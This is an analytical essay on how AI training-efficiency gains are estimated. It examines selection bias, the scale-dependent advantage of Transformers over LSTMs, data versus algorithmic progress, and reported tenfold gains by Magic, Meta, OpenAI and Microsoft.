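To include a model in an estimate of efficiency gains, researchers need its release date, capability and training compute. Leading companies seldom publish training compute, so the few models with public figures strongly influence the results. In an extreme example from Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that rate continued for a year, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million. xAI had probably used a lot more compute than it needed, since nobody believes that methods improved so fast.

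Post-training can make an estimate of efficiency gains too low or too high. The 2024 study of language models excluded it, so it missed the gains from training models to reason step by step. Newer studies include part of the benefit but little of the compute, because companies rarely disclose how much compute they use for post-training. A model with a lot of post-training will then appear to have needed less compute than it did.

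Reasoning models also use more compute each time they answer, which a measure of training efficiency doesn't include. Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, released seven and a half months apart. The newer one did better with an eleventh of the training compute, but it wrote about seven times as much text to answer the same benchmark questions. Some of the compute apparently saved in training was instead used to run the model.

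Distillation, training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, causes a similar problem. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capability of the larger model BERT and took 3% of the compute to train. This apparent gain of more than thirty times depends on BERT having been trained first. Ho, Denain and colleagues tried to exclude distilled models, which is hard when developers don't say how they trained them. Scher included them because a company trying to catch up can normally learn from existing models.

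Developers may also tune newer models to benchmarks that did not exist when older models were built. This would make the older models look worse by comparison, so measured efficiency would rise faster than efficiency at useful work. Anson Ho expects this effect to be fairly small because models carry over some of what they learn to other tasks.

A more serious objection is that a fitted equation like the one from 2024 assumes all companies have equally good methods at a given date. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) showed how this assumption can distort the estimated rate. If the companies with the best methods also train on the most data, the fit will attribute their good results to the data, making β too high and estimated progress too slow. But a company with better methods might choose to use less data, because it can beat its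 rivals without more, and this would make β too low and estimated progress too fast. In Whitfill's simulations, with a true rate of 45% a year, a correlation of 0.5 between data and the hidden quality of a company's methods produced an estimate of 16.5%, and a correlation of −0.5 produced 93%.

Published estimates of β suggest the second kind of error. Experiments that hold the training method fixed give a β of about 0.37, while the 2024 fit gives about 0.04. If the experimental value is right and nothing else changes, the estimated growth rate is too high by a factor of about nine. The gain would fall from 2.7 times a year to about 12% a year, far below half an OOM, and the compute needed for a given loss would halve about every six years instead of every 8.4 months.

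Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, since the two values could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues had noticed the gap and suspected it came from the sizes of the models in their data. Most of the models fell in a range of compute where scaling laws with high and low exponents have similar slopes, which made it hard to distinguish between those laws by fitting the data.

A ninefold correction is also hard to reconcile with the more direct measurements. With a halving time of six years, the compute needed to match AlexNet would have fallen by little more than half between 2012 and 2019, but Hernandez and Brown retrained the models and found that it had fallen 44-fold. That result is for images, but for language, the fixed-level comparisons in the 2024 study, which do not use β, gave halving times of 6 to 15 months. The newer studies also avoid the problem, by estimating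 the effect of compute within families of models that share a training method, though they have only two or three families. So the true rate is probably not nine times lower. However, the confidence interval around the fitted rate does not include this kind of error, because it covers only the errors that the equation allows for.

### Catch-up progress and frontier progress

The estimates also mix two quantities. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match a capability that some model has already reached. Frontier progress is the improvement that better methods bring to the most capable models. Measuring it means finding how much compute an old method would need to equal today's best model. Hernandez and Brown define effective compute this way, imagining that developers scale up 2012 designs until they match 2018 systems. No one has run that experiment, because it would be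 far too expensive, so researchers extrapolate from smaller models.

If a new method gave the same efficiency gain at every scale, and if copying were no easier than leading, the two rates would be equal. The 2024 equation assumes they are equal, because its gain depends only on the date. In practice, catch-up may well be faster. A follower can distil the leader's model or use it to write training data, and it knows the goal is attainable. It can also look efficient only because the leader wasted compute.

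Frontier progress could be the faster of the two in other cases. Hernandez and Brown think the largest gains often come before anyone has reached a capability. They say that mastering the board game Go simply by scaling up an earlier game-playing system could easily have taken a thousand times as much compute as AlphaGo, the program that succeeded. A fixed-level measurement starts only when the first model reaches the level, so it leaves out the gains that made that first success possible. Hernandez and Brown therefore expected their figure of 44 to be an underestimate.

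Aschenbrenner states part of his forecast as catch-up progress, a hundredfold fall in the cost of a GPT-4-level model. But he then adds the same 2 OOM to the growth in physical compute to predict how much better the best models will be, which requires frontier progress. The burden-of-proof argument must also apply to frontier progress if it is to support his conclusion. Catch-up could continue for some time after frontier progress stopped, because developers could still find cheaper ways to reproduce the best existing model.

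Scher's 16 to 60 times a year therefore does little to support the argument, although it matters a lot for how quickly a new capability spreads. The estimate closest to what the argument requires is the 6 times a year that Ho, Denain and colleagues found for the most capable models, excluding distilled ones as far as possible. They estimate that better methods would raise capability by about 0.3 units a year with no growth in compute, a little over half the 0.55 units a year by which the best models were improving. The 3.5 times a year from time horizons is also relevant, because it covers a range of models, including the leading ones. Both estimates are at least as high as Aschenbrenner's 3.2, but their intervals are wide enough to include much slower progress.

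### How far the record supports a steady trend

Good evidence shows that efficiency has kept improving. Researchers have found substantial gains in image, translation and general language tasks, both by retraining old designs and by using statistical methods, which have different weaknesses. Simple comparisons between models also show gains. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a small model from 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 but scored far higher on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. According to Epoch AI, results like this imply a gain of 2 to 5 times a year. Anyone who argued that efficiency had barely improved since 2012 would have to explain all of these findings another way.

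The evidence for a constant rate is much weaker. The two studies behind Aschenbrenner's figure show a straight-line trend because their equations allow no other shape. Erdil and Besiroglu warn against concluding from their work that the pace was constant, because they had too little data to test it. Ho and colleagues ran a limited test, comparing the pace of progress before and after each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was faster afterwards in every case, markedly for 2017 and slightly for the others, but the test could easily have missed moderate changes.

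The retrained image models are more direct evidence, and their gains were uneven. GoogLeNet brought a 4.3-fold gain in 2014. No design that Hernandez and Brown tested improved on it until 2017, when two new ones raised the total gain to 21-fold. The total reached 44-fold in 2019. A line fits these points reasonably well over the seven years, but there was no progress in 2015 and 2016. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* likewise concludes that progress in language models came more in jumps than a smooth exponential would suggest.

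No single rate has strong support. In October 2026, Tadepalli noted in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that estimates of efficiency progress still differed by an order of magnitude. In his model of whether AI research could accelerate itself without more computing hardware or researchers, this rate accounted for 45% of the uncertainty, more than all the other inputs combined.

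Half an OOM a year is a reasonable central figure for the period up to 2023, though the true rate at the frontier could plausibly have been anywhere from 2 to 6 times a year. Over four years, the low end of that range compounds to a 16-fold gain and the high end to nearly 1,300-fold. Based on this record, forecasters have good reason to expect further gains, but much less reason to expect a hundredfold gain by any particular date.

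## Did the gains come from many discoveries or a few?

Aschenbrenner trusts the efficiency trend because he thinks many separate discoveries produced it, so that lucky and unlucky years cancel out. Measuring the trend more precisely would not show whether he is right, because efficiency could rise 2.7 times a year through hundreds of small improvements, through one large improvement whose benefit grows as developers train bigger models, or through steadily better training data with hardly any new ideas about training. To find out which happened, researchers have to separate a modern training method into its components and measure what each contributes.

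### Retraining the old methods

Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT did this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They posted it in November 2025 and later revised it to include larger runs of the oldest network and a lower total.

They built a small modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapped one component at a time for an older equivalent, and measured how much more compute the altered network needed to reach a fixed loss. The revision lists these gains:

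| Newer component | Older component | What it does | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each layer | Normalisation after each layer | Keeps the numbers inside the network in a workable range | 1.87 times |
| AdamW optimiser | Stochastic gradient descent | Turns errors into corrections to the parameters | 1.67 times |
| Rotary position encoding | Sinusoidal encoding | Represents word order | 1.44 times |
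| SwiGLU activation | GeLU activation | Transforms the signal inside each layer | 1.17 times |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Inverse-square-root schedule | Changes the size of the corrections during training | Under 1.05 times |

No single component in the table doubled efficiency. Gundlach and colleagues also measured the components' combined effect by training a "Retro Transformer", which has the older version of everything in the table except the optimiser. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that the modern network should be 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. The researchers suspect that an old component fits badly into a network designed around its replacement, so swapping it in alone reduces efficiency more than going back to the complete old design.

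Some improvements are hard to test in such a small network. One is mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network processes each token. Gundlach and colleagues credited it with a twofold gain, based on other people's experiments. They excluded better training data and better tokenisers (the software that cuts text into tokens) from their totals because published estimates were too uncertain.

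### A gain that grows with scale

The big gain came from an earlier change, the switch from LSTMs (long short-term memory networks) to Transformers. Before 2017, leading language models were often LSTMs, which read one token at a time and carry a running summary forward. A Transformer can compare each token directly with all the earlier ones. For the first version, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs with 1.6 million to 11 million parameters and Transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million. Even the largest was about one-fiftieth the size of GPT-2.

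At a loss of 5.3, which is poor, the LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute as the modern Transformer. At a better loss of 4.4 it needed 26 times as much. Epoch AI places these two measurements at about 10¹⁵ and 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. If the gain follows a power law, f(C) = kCᵖ, the two points fix the exponent:

p = ln(26 ÷ 6.3) ÷ ln(30) ≈ 0.42

Each tenfold increase in compute then multiplies the gain by about 2.6, which makes the improvement scale-dependent. The gaps between the modern and retro Transformers and between the two optimisers hardly changed with scale.

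Gundlach and colleagues found one other scale-dependent change, in how developers divide compute between a bigger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues had advised putting most of any extra compute into a bigger model. In 2022 a team at DeepMind, using a model called Chinchilla, found that parameters and text should grow in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much compute the earlier advice would waste if DeepMind's fitted formula is correct. They didn't train models to measure the gain. The two approaches are about equally efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP, and the newer one is roughly ten times as efficient at frontier scale, according to *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. The calculation assumes that developers followed the earlier advice and then switched to DeepMind's,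 but for many models outsiders don't know which they used.

To estimate progress over time from these results, Gundlach and colleagues assumed that the compute behind notable models grew by a factor of 4.2 each year, and calculated the gain over an LSTM at each year's compute. In the November 2025 version of the paper, the total gain by 2025 is a factor of 21,400. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers contributes a factor of 846, the Chinchilla correction nearly 10, and everything else about 2.5. Measured in orders of magnitude, the first two changes account for 91% of the progress.

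For 2012 to 2023, the same version gives a gain of 6,930 times, or 2.23 times a year, while Ho and colleagues estimated 22,000 times. The revision lowers the total gain at 2023 compute to 3,360 times, but the two changes still account for 88% of it.

Most of this growth required no further discovery. Once developers had switched to Transformers, every larger training run widened the efficiency gap with LSTMs, which hardly anyone was still training. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers that are identical except that each is trained with more compute than the last. Their efficiency gain over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, while their gain over an ordinary Transformer stays at two times.

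Forethought calculates that if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, efficiency would have risen 155-fold from 2017 to 2025 instead of 21,400-fold. It would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7, and almost all of the gain would have come from the switch to the Transformer. Aschenbrenner's footnote put the Transformer's gain at very roughly tenfold. By these estimates, it was 6-fold in a tiny experiment and about 90-fold at the scale of 2017, so a single figure for it has little meaning.

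### How far the line can stretch

The largest gap between the LSTM and the Transformer that anyone measured in these experiments was a few tens of times. The hundreds and thousands come from extending a line. Starting from 6.3 times at 10¹⁵ FLOP, an exponent of 0.42 gives

6.3 × (10²³ ÷ 10¹⁵)^0.42 ≈ 14,000 times

at 10²³ FLOP. That is eight orders of magnitude above the starting point, and the two measurements span only one and a half. The published fit has a similar weakness. Gundlach and colleagues fitted their curves to results from 10¹⁶ FLOP upwards, and Epoch AI notes that the LSTM runs in the first version stayed below 10¹⁷. So the LSTM's slope came from less than one order of magnitude of compute, and they extended it over about six.

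Over that distance, small changes in slope greatly change the estimated gain. In the revision, the part of the loss above its floor falls as compute to the power −0.067 for the LSTM and −0.093 for the Transformer. The gain therefore grows as compute to the power 0.28 if we measure the LSTM's compute, or 0.39 if we measure the Transformer's. Starting again from 6.3 times, eight orders of magnitude of growth in compute would give a gain of about 1,100 times with the lower exponent and 8,000 times with the higher one. In a similar check, Gundlach and colleagues kept the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP and varied the difference between the two slopes by 25% either way. Their estimate of the total gain, 3,360 times, then ranged from 485 to 35,860 times.

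The comparison may also have been unfair to the LSTM. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers and published very little about scaling LSTMs, so better settings for the LSTM might narrow the gap. Similarly, researchers long thought that stochastic gradient descent was much worse than newer optimisers for training Transformers, until a 2025 study nearly closed the gap by choosing better settings.

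The general pattern looks more reliable than the totals, because in Gundlach and colleagues' checks the same two changes supplied most of the progress whichever slope they used. A team at the University of Chicago had reached a related conclusion from earlier research and some small tests of its own. The team reports in Epoch AI's *how fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate, and that researchers could not simply scale them up from small versions.

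It is less clear that scale-dependence explains the trend that Ho and colleagues measured. Their data include many models from after 2018, trained at different dates with different amounts of compute. If later models did no better than earlier ones with the same compute, the fitted equation should have shown no progress. But compute rose steadily over time, so the effects of compute and date are hard to separate.

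There may also have been more than two large changes. The twofold gain that Gundlach and colleagues allowed for mixture of experts could be far too low. Forethought cites one study that estimates a sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOP and another that estimates a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP, with the gain still growing with scale in both. These estimates strengthen the case for scale-dependence, but they also support Aschenbrenner, because developers adopted mixture of experts in large language models well after the Transformer.

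### The case that most of the progress is in data

Gundlach and colleagues used the same web text throughout, so their experiments don't measure the effect of better data. Beren Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that data explains most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress, at least in recent years. He argues from experience in the field and says he has no detailed evidence.

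Millidge compares Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, with Qwen3, which Alibaba released in 2025. The two have practically the same architecture and training setup, but Qwen3 performs far better. Llama 2 learned mostly from loosely filtered web pages, while Qwen3 learned from vast amounts of synthetic text (text written by other models), including mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions that resemble the tasks used to test models. From 2022 to 2024, Millidge says, developers mainly enlarged their models and improved their data, while core methods stayed much the same. He adds that Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that sell human-written and human-labelled data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, and that as far as he could tell, most of it came from large AI developers.

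The comparison is imperfect because Qwen3's dataset was also bigger, and a model of a given size uses more compute when it trains on more text. Alibaba also chose data that suited the tests, so part of the improvement may be limited to things that people test. Millidge makes a similar point when he guesses that Llama 2 still knows more about obscure forum posts from 2008.

He proposed settling the matter by training old and new architectures on old and new data, in every combination. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), published on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, describes such an experiment. The researchers took one public training recipe and one public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained the combinations with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. The oldest pair combined the GPT-2 recipe with web pages linked from Reddit, and the newest combined the recipe for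 OLMo 2, an open model, with a heavily filtered web crawl. The researchers scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks because loss is not comparable between models trained on different text.

Better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times more efficient. Measured in orders of magnitude, data supplied about two-thirds of the progress. Changing both together improved efficiency by 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over the six years, which is less than the 44 times expected from multiplying the two separate gains.

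These models were also tiny, and the researchers suspect that filtering matters less at larger scales. A large model can absorb almost everything, including bad text that would waste a small model's limited capacity. Many recipe improvements make very large training runs stable, so they don't help small runs that are already stable. Both effects would make data look more important in this experiment than it is at the frontier. The experiment also left out synthetic data and text by paid experts, which Millidge emphasises, and this could make data look less important than it is.

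The data explanation and the scale explanation mostly concern different measurements, so they conflict less than they seem to. The 22,000-fold estimate is based on loss on fixed collections of test text, which better training data lowers only a little. The newer and higher estimates use benchmarks, where well-chosen data helps a lot. These estimates also come almost entirely from Transformers, so the switch from LSTMs can't explain them. Anson Ho of Epoch AI thinks both explanations are important. In favour of data, he points out that models improved over the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute.

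### Byrnes's account of progress since 2018

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes (2026) combines the two explanations. Byrnes researches AI safety and says he has never trained a large language model. He heavily revised the essay in February 2026 after readers objected to the first version.

He treats the Transformer, with well-chosen settings, as one very important idea. He estimates that all other improvements to the core learning method since 2018 have together produced less than a tenfold gain, or about 30% a year. He credits mixture of experts with a gain of 2 or 3 times, the smaller changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested with less than 1.5 times, and changes they did not test with perhaps 2 times. Multiplying the high ends of these estimates gives a gain of 9 times.

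Byrnes puts the remaining progress in other categories:

- Some methods let models handle much longer texts. He considers them very important but can't put a number on them.
- Engineers adapt training software to particular chips. This work can save a lot of money, but it has a ceiling, since no program can use more than 100% of a chip's speed.
- Better data raises capability, by an amount he can't state precisely.
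- Some changes give models new abilities, such as step-by-step reasoning, and he doesn't think "efficiency" describes them well.

As a check, he uses nanochat, a small open project by Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI. OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train GPT-2 in 2019. Karpathy matched its score on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 600 times less, seven years later. Byrnes suggests that this could break down as follows:

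600 ≈ 6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (core methods) × 2.5 (software for particular chips) × 8 (better data)

Only the total, a 600-fold saving, was measured. Byrnes chose the factors to see whether his account could reproduce it, and other combinations would work as well. On his split, the efficiency gain is 5 × 8, or 40 times in seven years, because cheaper hardware and better use of chips don't reduce the number of operations that training needs. Aschenbrenner's rate of half an order of magnitude a year would have given about 3,200 times, which is more than efficiency could have contributed even if it accounted for the whole saving. But nanochat only matches GPT-2, so this comparison leaves out improvements that help only much larger models.

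### Does Amodei's figure count some gains twice?

In the essay where he described compute multipliers, Amodei guessed that efficiency was improving by about 4 times a year. Byrnes points out that this rate would multiply efficiency by 16,000 over seven years, which he can't reconcile with how little the core methods have changed. He suspects that the figure includes gains that forecasters also count as growth in compute.

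Suppose a company doubles its number of chips. The chips now spend more time waiting for one another, and the share of their peak speed that the company uses falls from 60% to 40%. Its engineers then restore it to 60%. This raises output by half, which Amodei might call a multiplier of 1.5, but the company now performs only twice as many operations as it did at the start. A forecaster who multiplies the doubling of compute by an efficiency gain of 1.5 will conclude that effective compute has tripled. Byrnes also gives the example of a new chip that works faster with shorter numbers. Engineers have to adapt the training method before they can use the feature, but statistics on what a dollar of hardware can do already include the saving.

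Amodei's wording makes this reading plausible. His examples include running a model more efficiently on its hardware, and he says that new generations of hardware have the same effect. He adds that his team's earlier estimate of 1.68 times a year left out both. His figure of 4 may therefore be a reasonable guess at how fast the cost of training is falling. But multiplying it by growth in compute, as Aschenbrenner does with his own, narrower efficiency figure, would count some gains twice.

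One reader pointed out to Byrnes that Amodei was guessing at the current rate, not an average over seven years. Byrnes accepted this but thought Amodei must still have had at least 3,000 times in mind, because three of the tenfold multipliers that companies find "every once in a while" already make 1,000. Byrnes is guessing at what Amodei meant, and progress could well have been slower when far fewer people worked on it.

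Another commenter argued that open data contradict the low estimate for core methods. The commenter counted six changes that Gundlach and colleagues had tested and more than forty that the field had produced. Muon, an optimiser that they had not tested, gave a gain of about 2 times by itself. The commenter also compared three families of models trained without distillation or synthetic data. DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, reached the same score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, with about a tenth of the compute that two open families from 2023 needed.

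Byrnes raised his estimate for core methods from 3–5 times to 10 partly because of these replies, but he did not accept the Gopher comparison. DeepMind had trained Gopher on about twenty times as much text from books, so data could explain the result. The comparison is also poor evidence of progress because the more efficient model was the older one. It does show that companies can differ tenfold in efficiency at about the same time, which makes any trend drawn through their models less certain.

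A member of Gundlach's team also replied that Muon and several other newer methods were probably important but came after the period the paper covers. That leaves open whether ideas have arrived faster since 2023. Millidge sees some signs that they have, in new optimisers, new forms of attention and the methods that made training by reinforcement learning work.

Others questioned the boundary between data and algorithms. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, learned entirely from games it played against itself. The discovery was the method that generated this new training data, and the same holds for much synthetic text. Whether a gain is credited to data or algorithms matters little for Aschenbrenner's forecast, since either kind reduces the compute needed just as much. But it does affect what the next gain will depend on, because better filtering of the web draws on a fixed stock of text,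 while generating useful text depends on the models that write it.

### How often a company measures

Scale-dependence distorts a measurement most when the old and new methods use very different amounts of compute. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson (2026) argues that companies probably avoid most of this distortion because they compare each model with a recent one. Davidson asks whether AI systems could rapidly improve AI without more hardware, in which case only gains at constant compute would count. He illustrates the point with invented numbers.

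A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one, using new methods, with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. From the scaling law for its 2025 methods, it works out that they would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model. It reports a gain of

10²⁶ ÷ (3 × 10²⁵) ≈ 3.3 times.

Part of that gain may appear only because the second run was bigger. To remove this part, the company could train a model with the 2026 methods and the old budget of 10²⁵ FLOP. Suppose the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that smaller model. The gain at constant compute is then

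(2.5 × 10²⁵) ÷ 10²⁵ = 2.5 times.

In Davidson's example, the usual method overstates the gain by a third. In the comparison with the LSTM, holding compute at 10¹⁸ FLOP reduced the total gain from 21,400 times to 155 times. The difference is much smaller in Davidson's example because compute grew only threefold between measurements and the company used the previous year's methods as its baseline. If its researchers had found nothing new in 2026, both calculations would have given a gain of exactly one.

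Davidson is guessing about what companies do, and asks them to publish both numbers. An annual comparison could still mislead if the improvement depended very strongly on scale or if compute jumped a hundredfold in a year. But scale-dependence casts much more doubt on the long historical trend than on a company's claim about its last few months, though such claims have other problems.

### What a trend made of two changes can support

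Aschenbrenner forecast gains relative to GPT-4, which was already a Transformer. The advantage of Transformers over LSTMs may keep growing as developers add compute, and a chart that starts from the LSTM would then show efficiency rising steadily. But that growth does not reduce the compute needed to train a GPT-4-level model. It also does not improve the best models beyond what the added compute already gives them, and Aschenbrenner counts that compute separately. To reach his forecast, developers need improvements that GPT-4 did not have.

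If two changes supplied about nine-tenths of the progress between 2012 and 2023, a decade of exponential growth gives a forecaster only two large events to learn from. If changes of this size arrive at random, at a rate of two every eleven years, the chance of seeing none in a given four years is e^(−8/11), or 48%. Counting mixture of experts as a third would lower it to about 34%. With hundreds of comparable discoveries, a four-year gap would be almost impossible. The rate is very uncertain with only two events, so the 48% is only an illustration, but it shows how much Aschenbrenner's confidence depends on the third premise, that luck averages out.

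Smaller improvements and better data would continue in the meantime. On Byrnes's split of the nanochat saving, core methods and data together would give a gain of about 8 times in four years. The experiment that crossed old and new recipes with old and new data implies about 6 times. Both estimates are just below 10 times, the bottom of Aschenbrenner's range. They come from models that were no more capable than GPT-2 or were trained with very little compute, so they probably miss improvements that help only at scale. The benchmark estimates for recent Transformers are much higher, at least 6 times a year, though distillation and targeted data may account for some of that.

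This evidence still makes a halt unlikely, because smaller gains have kept coming from several sources. It gives much weaker support to the claim that gains will continue at the old rate. Forethought adds that scale-dependence makes past progress a less reliable guide, whether one is predicting a slowdown or continued gains. Each increase in compute may make it possible to use methods that were useless or invisible at smaller scales, but nobody can infer from the Transformer how many such methods there are or how much they are worth. Someone who predicts a slowdown has to argue that few are left. Aschenbrenner also needs evidence that there are enough of them, and the trend line can't provide it because it mostly reflects the growing advantage of a 2017 design.

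## What do the reported tenfold gains measure?

In 2025 and 2026, several developers reported roughly tenfold efficiency gains. They compared one Transformer with another, so the growing advantage of Transformers over LSTMs can't explain their figures. If the claims hold up, researchers were still finding large improvements after GPT-4. Interpreting such a claim requires knowing the developer's baseline, how it measured capability, which compute it counted, and how large a run it tested.

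### Magic's gain over open-weight models

The most detailed claim comes from Magic, a start-up that builds coding models. According to its *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), Magic's training method needs less than a tenth of the compute used to train the leading open-weight base models. Base models have had only pre-training, the first stage of training. Magic compared its own base models with two versions of DeepSeek V4, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra.

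Magic measured capability in bits per byte, the average number of bits a model needs to encode each byte of a text. A model that predicts the text better needs fewer bits. This form of loss can be compared across models that split text into tokens differently. The test texts were private code, recent research papers with few citations, and worked solutions to private maths problems. Magic calculated the compute for each training run as 6 × parameters × tokens, which leaves out the experiments that led to the method.

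Magic's runs ranged from about 10²¹ to 10²⁴ FLOP. Magic drew a curve through their scores and read off how much compute its method needs to match each baseline. On private code, a run with about half of GPT-3's compute scored 0.202 bits per byte, the same as DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was trained with almost 50 times as much compute as that run. Every baseline's score fell between the scores of Magic's smallest and largest runs, so Magic did not have to extrapolate.

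| Test text | Gain over DeepSeek V4 Flash | Over DeepSeek V4 Pro | Over Kimi K2 | Over Nemotron 3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private code | 29 | 48 | 31 | 47 |
| Research papers, all subjects | 24 | 45 | 41 | 35 |
| Worked maths solutions | 72 | 127 | 58 | 15 |
| Computer science papers | 62 | 120 | 108 | 69 |
| Engineering papers | 26 | 48 | 49 | 38 |
| Physics papers | 16 | 29 | 29 | 24 |
| Maths papers | 12 | 21 | 16 | 22 |

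These gains range from 12 to 127. In the row for worked maths solutions, the gain changes more than eightfold depending on the baseline, even though Magic's models and the text stay the same. The smallest gain in each row shows how far Magic had moved beyond the best open method, and these range from 12 to 62.

The subject matters about as much. Against DeepSeek V4 Pro, the gain is 120-fold on computer science papers and 21-fold on maths papers. Magic wants a model for programming and AI research, so it gave less weight to local news, sport and facts about notable people. Some of the model's advantage over general-purpose models therefore comes from the choice of what it learns. Another developer could make the same choice, but its model would know less about everything else.

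As on Kaplan and colleagues' curve, a small improvement in prediction corresponds to a large multiple of compute. Magic's bits per byte on code fell by 9% from the 10²² run to the 10²³ run, and by another 4% from there to the 10²⁴ run. If a model scored 4% to 9% better for reasons unrelated to its training method, the difference would therefore look like a tenfold gain in compute efficiency. This could happen if its training data included similar documents, or text extracted with the same software.

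To guard against an accidental advantage, Magic removed test documents that shared a run of 96 characters with its training data, extracted the test papers with different software, and had another company, Fireworks, check the baselines' scores. These precautions make it unlikely that such an advantage was large enough to explain a 48-fold gain. The maths solutions are a weaker test, because Magic had a newer Kimi model write them, and a baseline trained on text in a similar style would predict them more easily.

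The baselines may also have used more compute than they needed to reach their scores. A developer that expects many people to use its model has a reason to train a smaller network on more text, which takes more training compute to reach the same score but makes the model cheaper to run. If DeepSeek or Moonshot did this, some of the compute counted as waste in Magic's comparison lowered the cost of running their models.

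Magic attributes its gain to tens of changes in the network design, the optimiser, the training objective and the data. Thirty changes that each gave a 1.14-fold gain would together give about a 50-fold gain. That is closer to the steady flow of small discoveries that Aschenbrenner describes than to a single breakthrough like the Transformer. Magic also found that many changes that help tiny models do nothing for large ones, so it needed larger runs to decide which to keep.

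### How the baseline changes the multiplier

When Meta announced its model Muse Spark in April 2026, it reported that its new pre-training method needed less than a tenth of the compute to match Llama 4 Maverick, its own model from a year earlier. It based the figure on a scaling law fitted to a series of small models. Llama 4 Maverick was a weak baseline. Magic estimates from Meta's published results that Muse Spark's gain in compute efficiency over Kimi K2 was only 3.3 times. Kimi K2 came out about three months after Llama 4 Maverick, so most of the difference between the two gains reflects how far Meta had fallen behind.

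Magic gives a gain of 2.5 times for Kimi K3, Moonshot's 2026 model, over Kimi K2. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and came close to the best closed models on popular benchmarks, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). The gain took about a year and was near the long-run rate of 2.7 times a year for language models, and it did not come from Moonshot catching up after a weak predecessor.

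The same two numbers allow a rough estimate of Magic's gain over newer models. On private code, its gain over Kimi K2 was 31 times. Dividing by 2.5 gives about 12 times over Kimi K3, and dividing by 3.3 gives about 9 times over Muse Spark. On maths papers, where the gain over Kimi K2 was 16 times, the results are about 6 and 5. These estimates combine gains that different companies measured on different texts, so they could easily be wrong by a factor of two. But they suggest that replacing a 2025 baseline with one from 2026 removes more than half of the multiplier.

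OpenAI's claim for GPT-4.5 used an even older baseline, GPT-4. In the system card, a safety document published with the model in February 2025, OpenAI wrote that GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4's "computational efficiency" by more than ten times, but it didn't define the term. The claim is about a full-sized model, OpenAI's largest at the time, which is an advantage over claims based on small experiments.

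GPT-4 was almost two years old by then, and a tenfold gain in two years matches Aschenbrenner's rate of half an order of magnitude a year. The gain would be good evidence for his trend if OpenAI meant a reduction in the training operations needed to reach the same capability. If "computational efficiency" also covers newer chips and better use of them, the figure has the same double-counting problem as Amodei's compute multipliers.

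### Microsoft's comparison with OpenAI

Microsoft chose a stronger competitor. On 15 October 2026, Microsoft AI (2026) announced the base model MAI-Base-2 in *Frontier Pre-training at Microsoft AI*. The model is a mixture of experts with 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 80 billion of them for each token. Faisal (2026) reports in *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard* that training took 38 days on 16,000 Nvidia chips. If each chip averaged 10¹⁵ operations a second, a plausible rate for that hardware, the run used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, dozens of times as much as Magic's largest run.

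That day Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, told staff that MAI-Base-2 was better than the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and had taken a quarter of the compute to train. He drew on confidential technical information that Microsoft holds about OpenAI's models, according to 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人* (2026), a Chinese news report that relays Business Insider. He also said the model needed a twelfth of the compute that DeepSeek's would, but didn't say which DeepSeek model he meant.

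The two comparisons probably measure different things. The figure of a quarter could be the ratio between two actual training runs, which would put OpenAI's at about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The figure of a twelfth can't be such a ratio if Suleyman meant DeepSeek V4 Pro, because Magic's figures imply that V4 Pro took about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, far less than MAI-Base-2. In that case, Microsoft must have estimated how much compute DeepSeek's method would need to produce a model as good as MAI-Base-2. That estimate would be about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 75 times the compute of DeepSeek's actual run, so it depends heavily on the shape of the curve used to extrapolate.

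Five weeks later, with OpenAI's permission, Microsoft published the result that MAI-Base-2 had scored 0.819 on OpenAI's own test text. The score is based on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers use perplexity to compare their models. Its logarithm is the loss in a scaling law. The two companies use the same tokeniser, so their scores are directly comparable. Suleyman now described the result as "in the same ballpark" as GPT-5.6 Sol's base model, a weaker claim than he had made to staff.

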